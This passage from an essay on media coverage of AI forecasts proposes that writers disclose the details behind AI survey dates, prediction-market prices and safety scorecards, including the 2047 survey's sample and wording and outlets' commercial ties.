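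The American Association for Public Opinion Research already expects pollsters to disclose who paid for a survey, whom they asked and exactly what they asked, and writers could report the same details about AI surveys. For the survey that produced the 2047 date, a writer could say that 2,778 AI researchers took part, about 15% of those invited responded, and the date referred to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The full wording matters most when a survey asks a similar question in two ways, as this one did. A safety scorecard could come with the number of graders, the publisher's funding and the gap between neighbouring scores.

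Adding these details takes writers a sentence and a few minutes, though a television network has less room for them than a newspaper. Platforms could supply them automatically with each price, but those that pay for coverage may not want viewers to see that a few hundred dollars produced the percentage on the screen. CNBC and other outlets with commercial ties to a platform would also need to disclose those ties every time, which CNBC has not always done.

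Nobody has tested whether such a line changes what readers believe. An experiment could show different groups the same price, with or without the details, and ask each group how likely the event is. The line also would not prevent selective quotation, because a writer can describe the 2047 figure accurately and omit the survey's other date, 2116.
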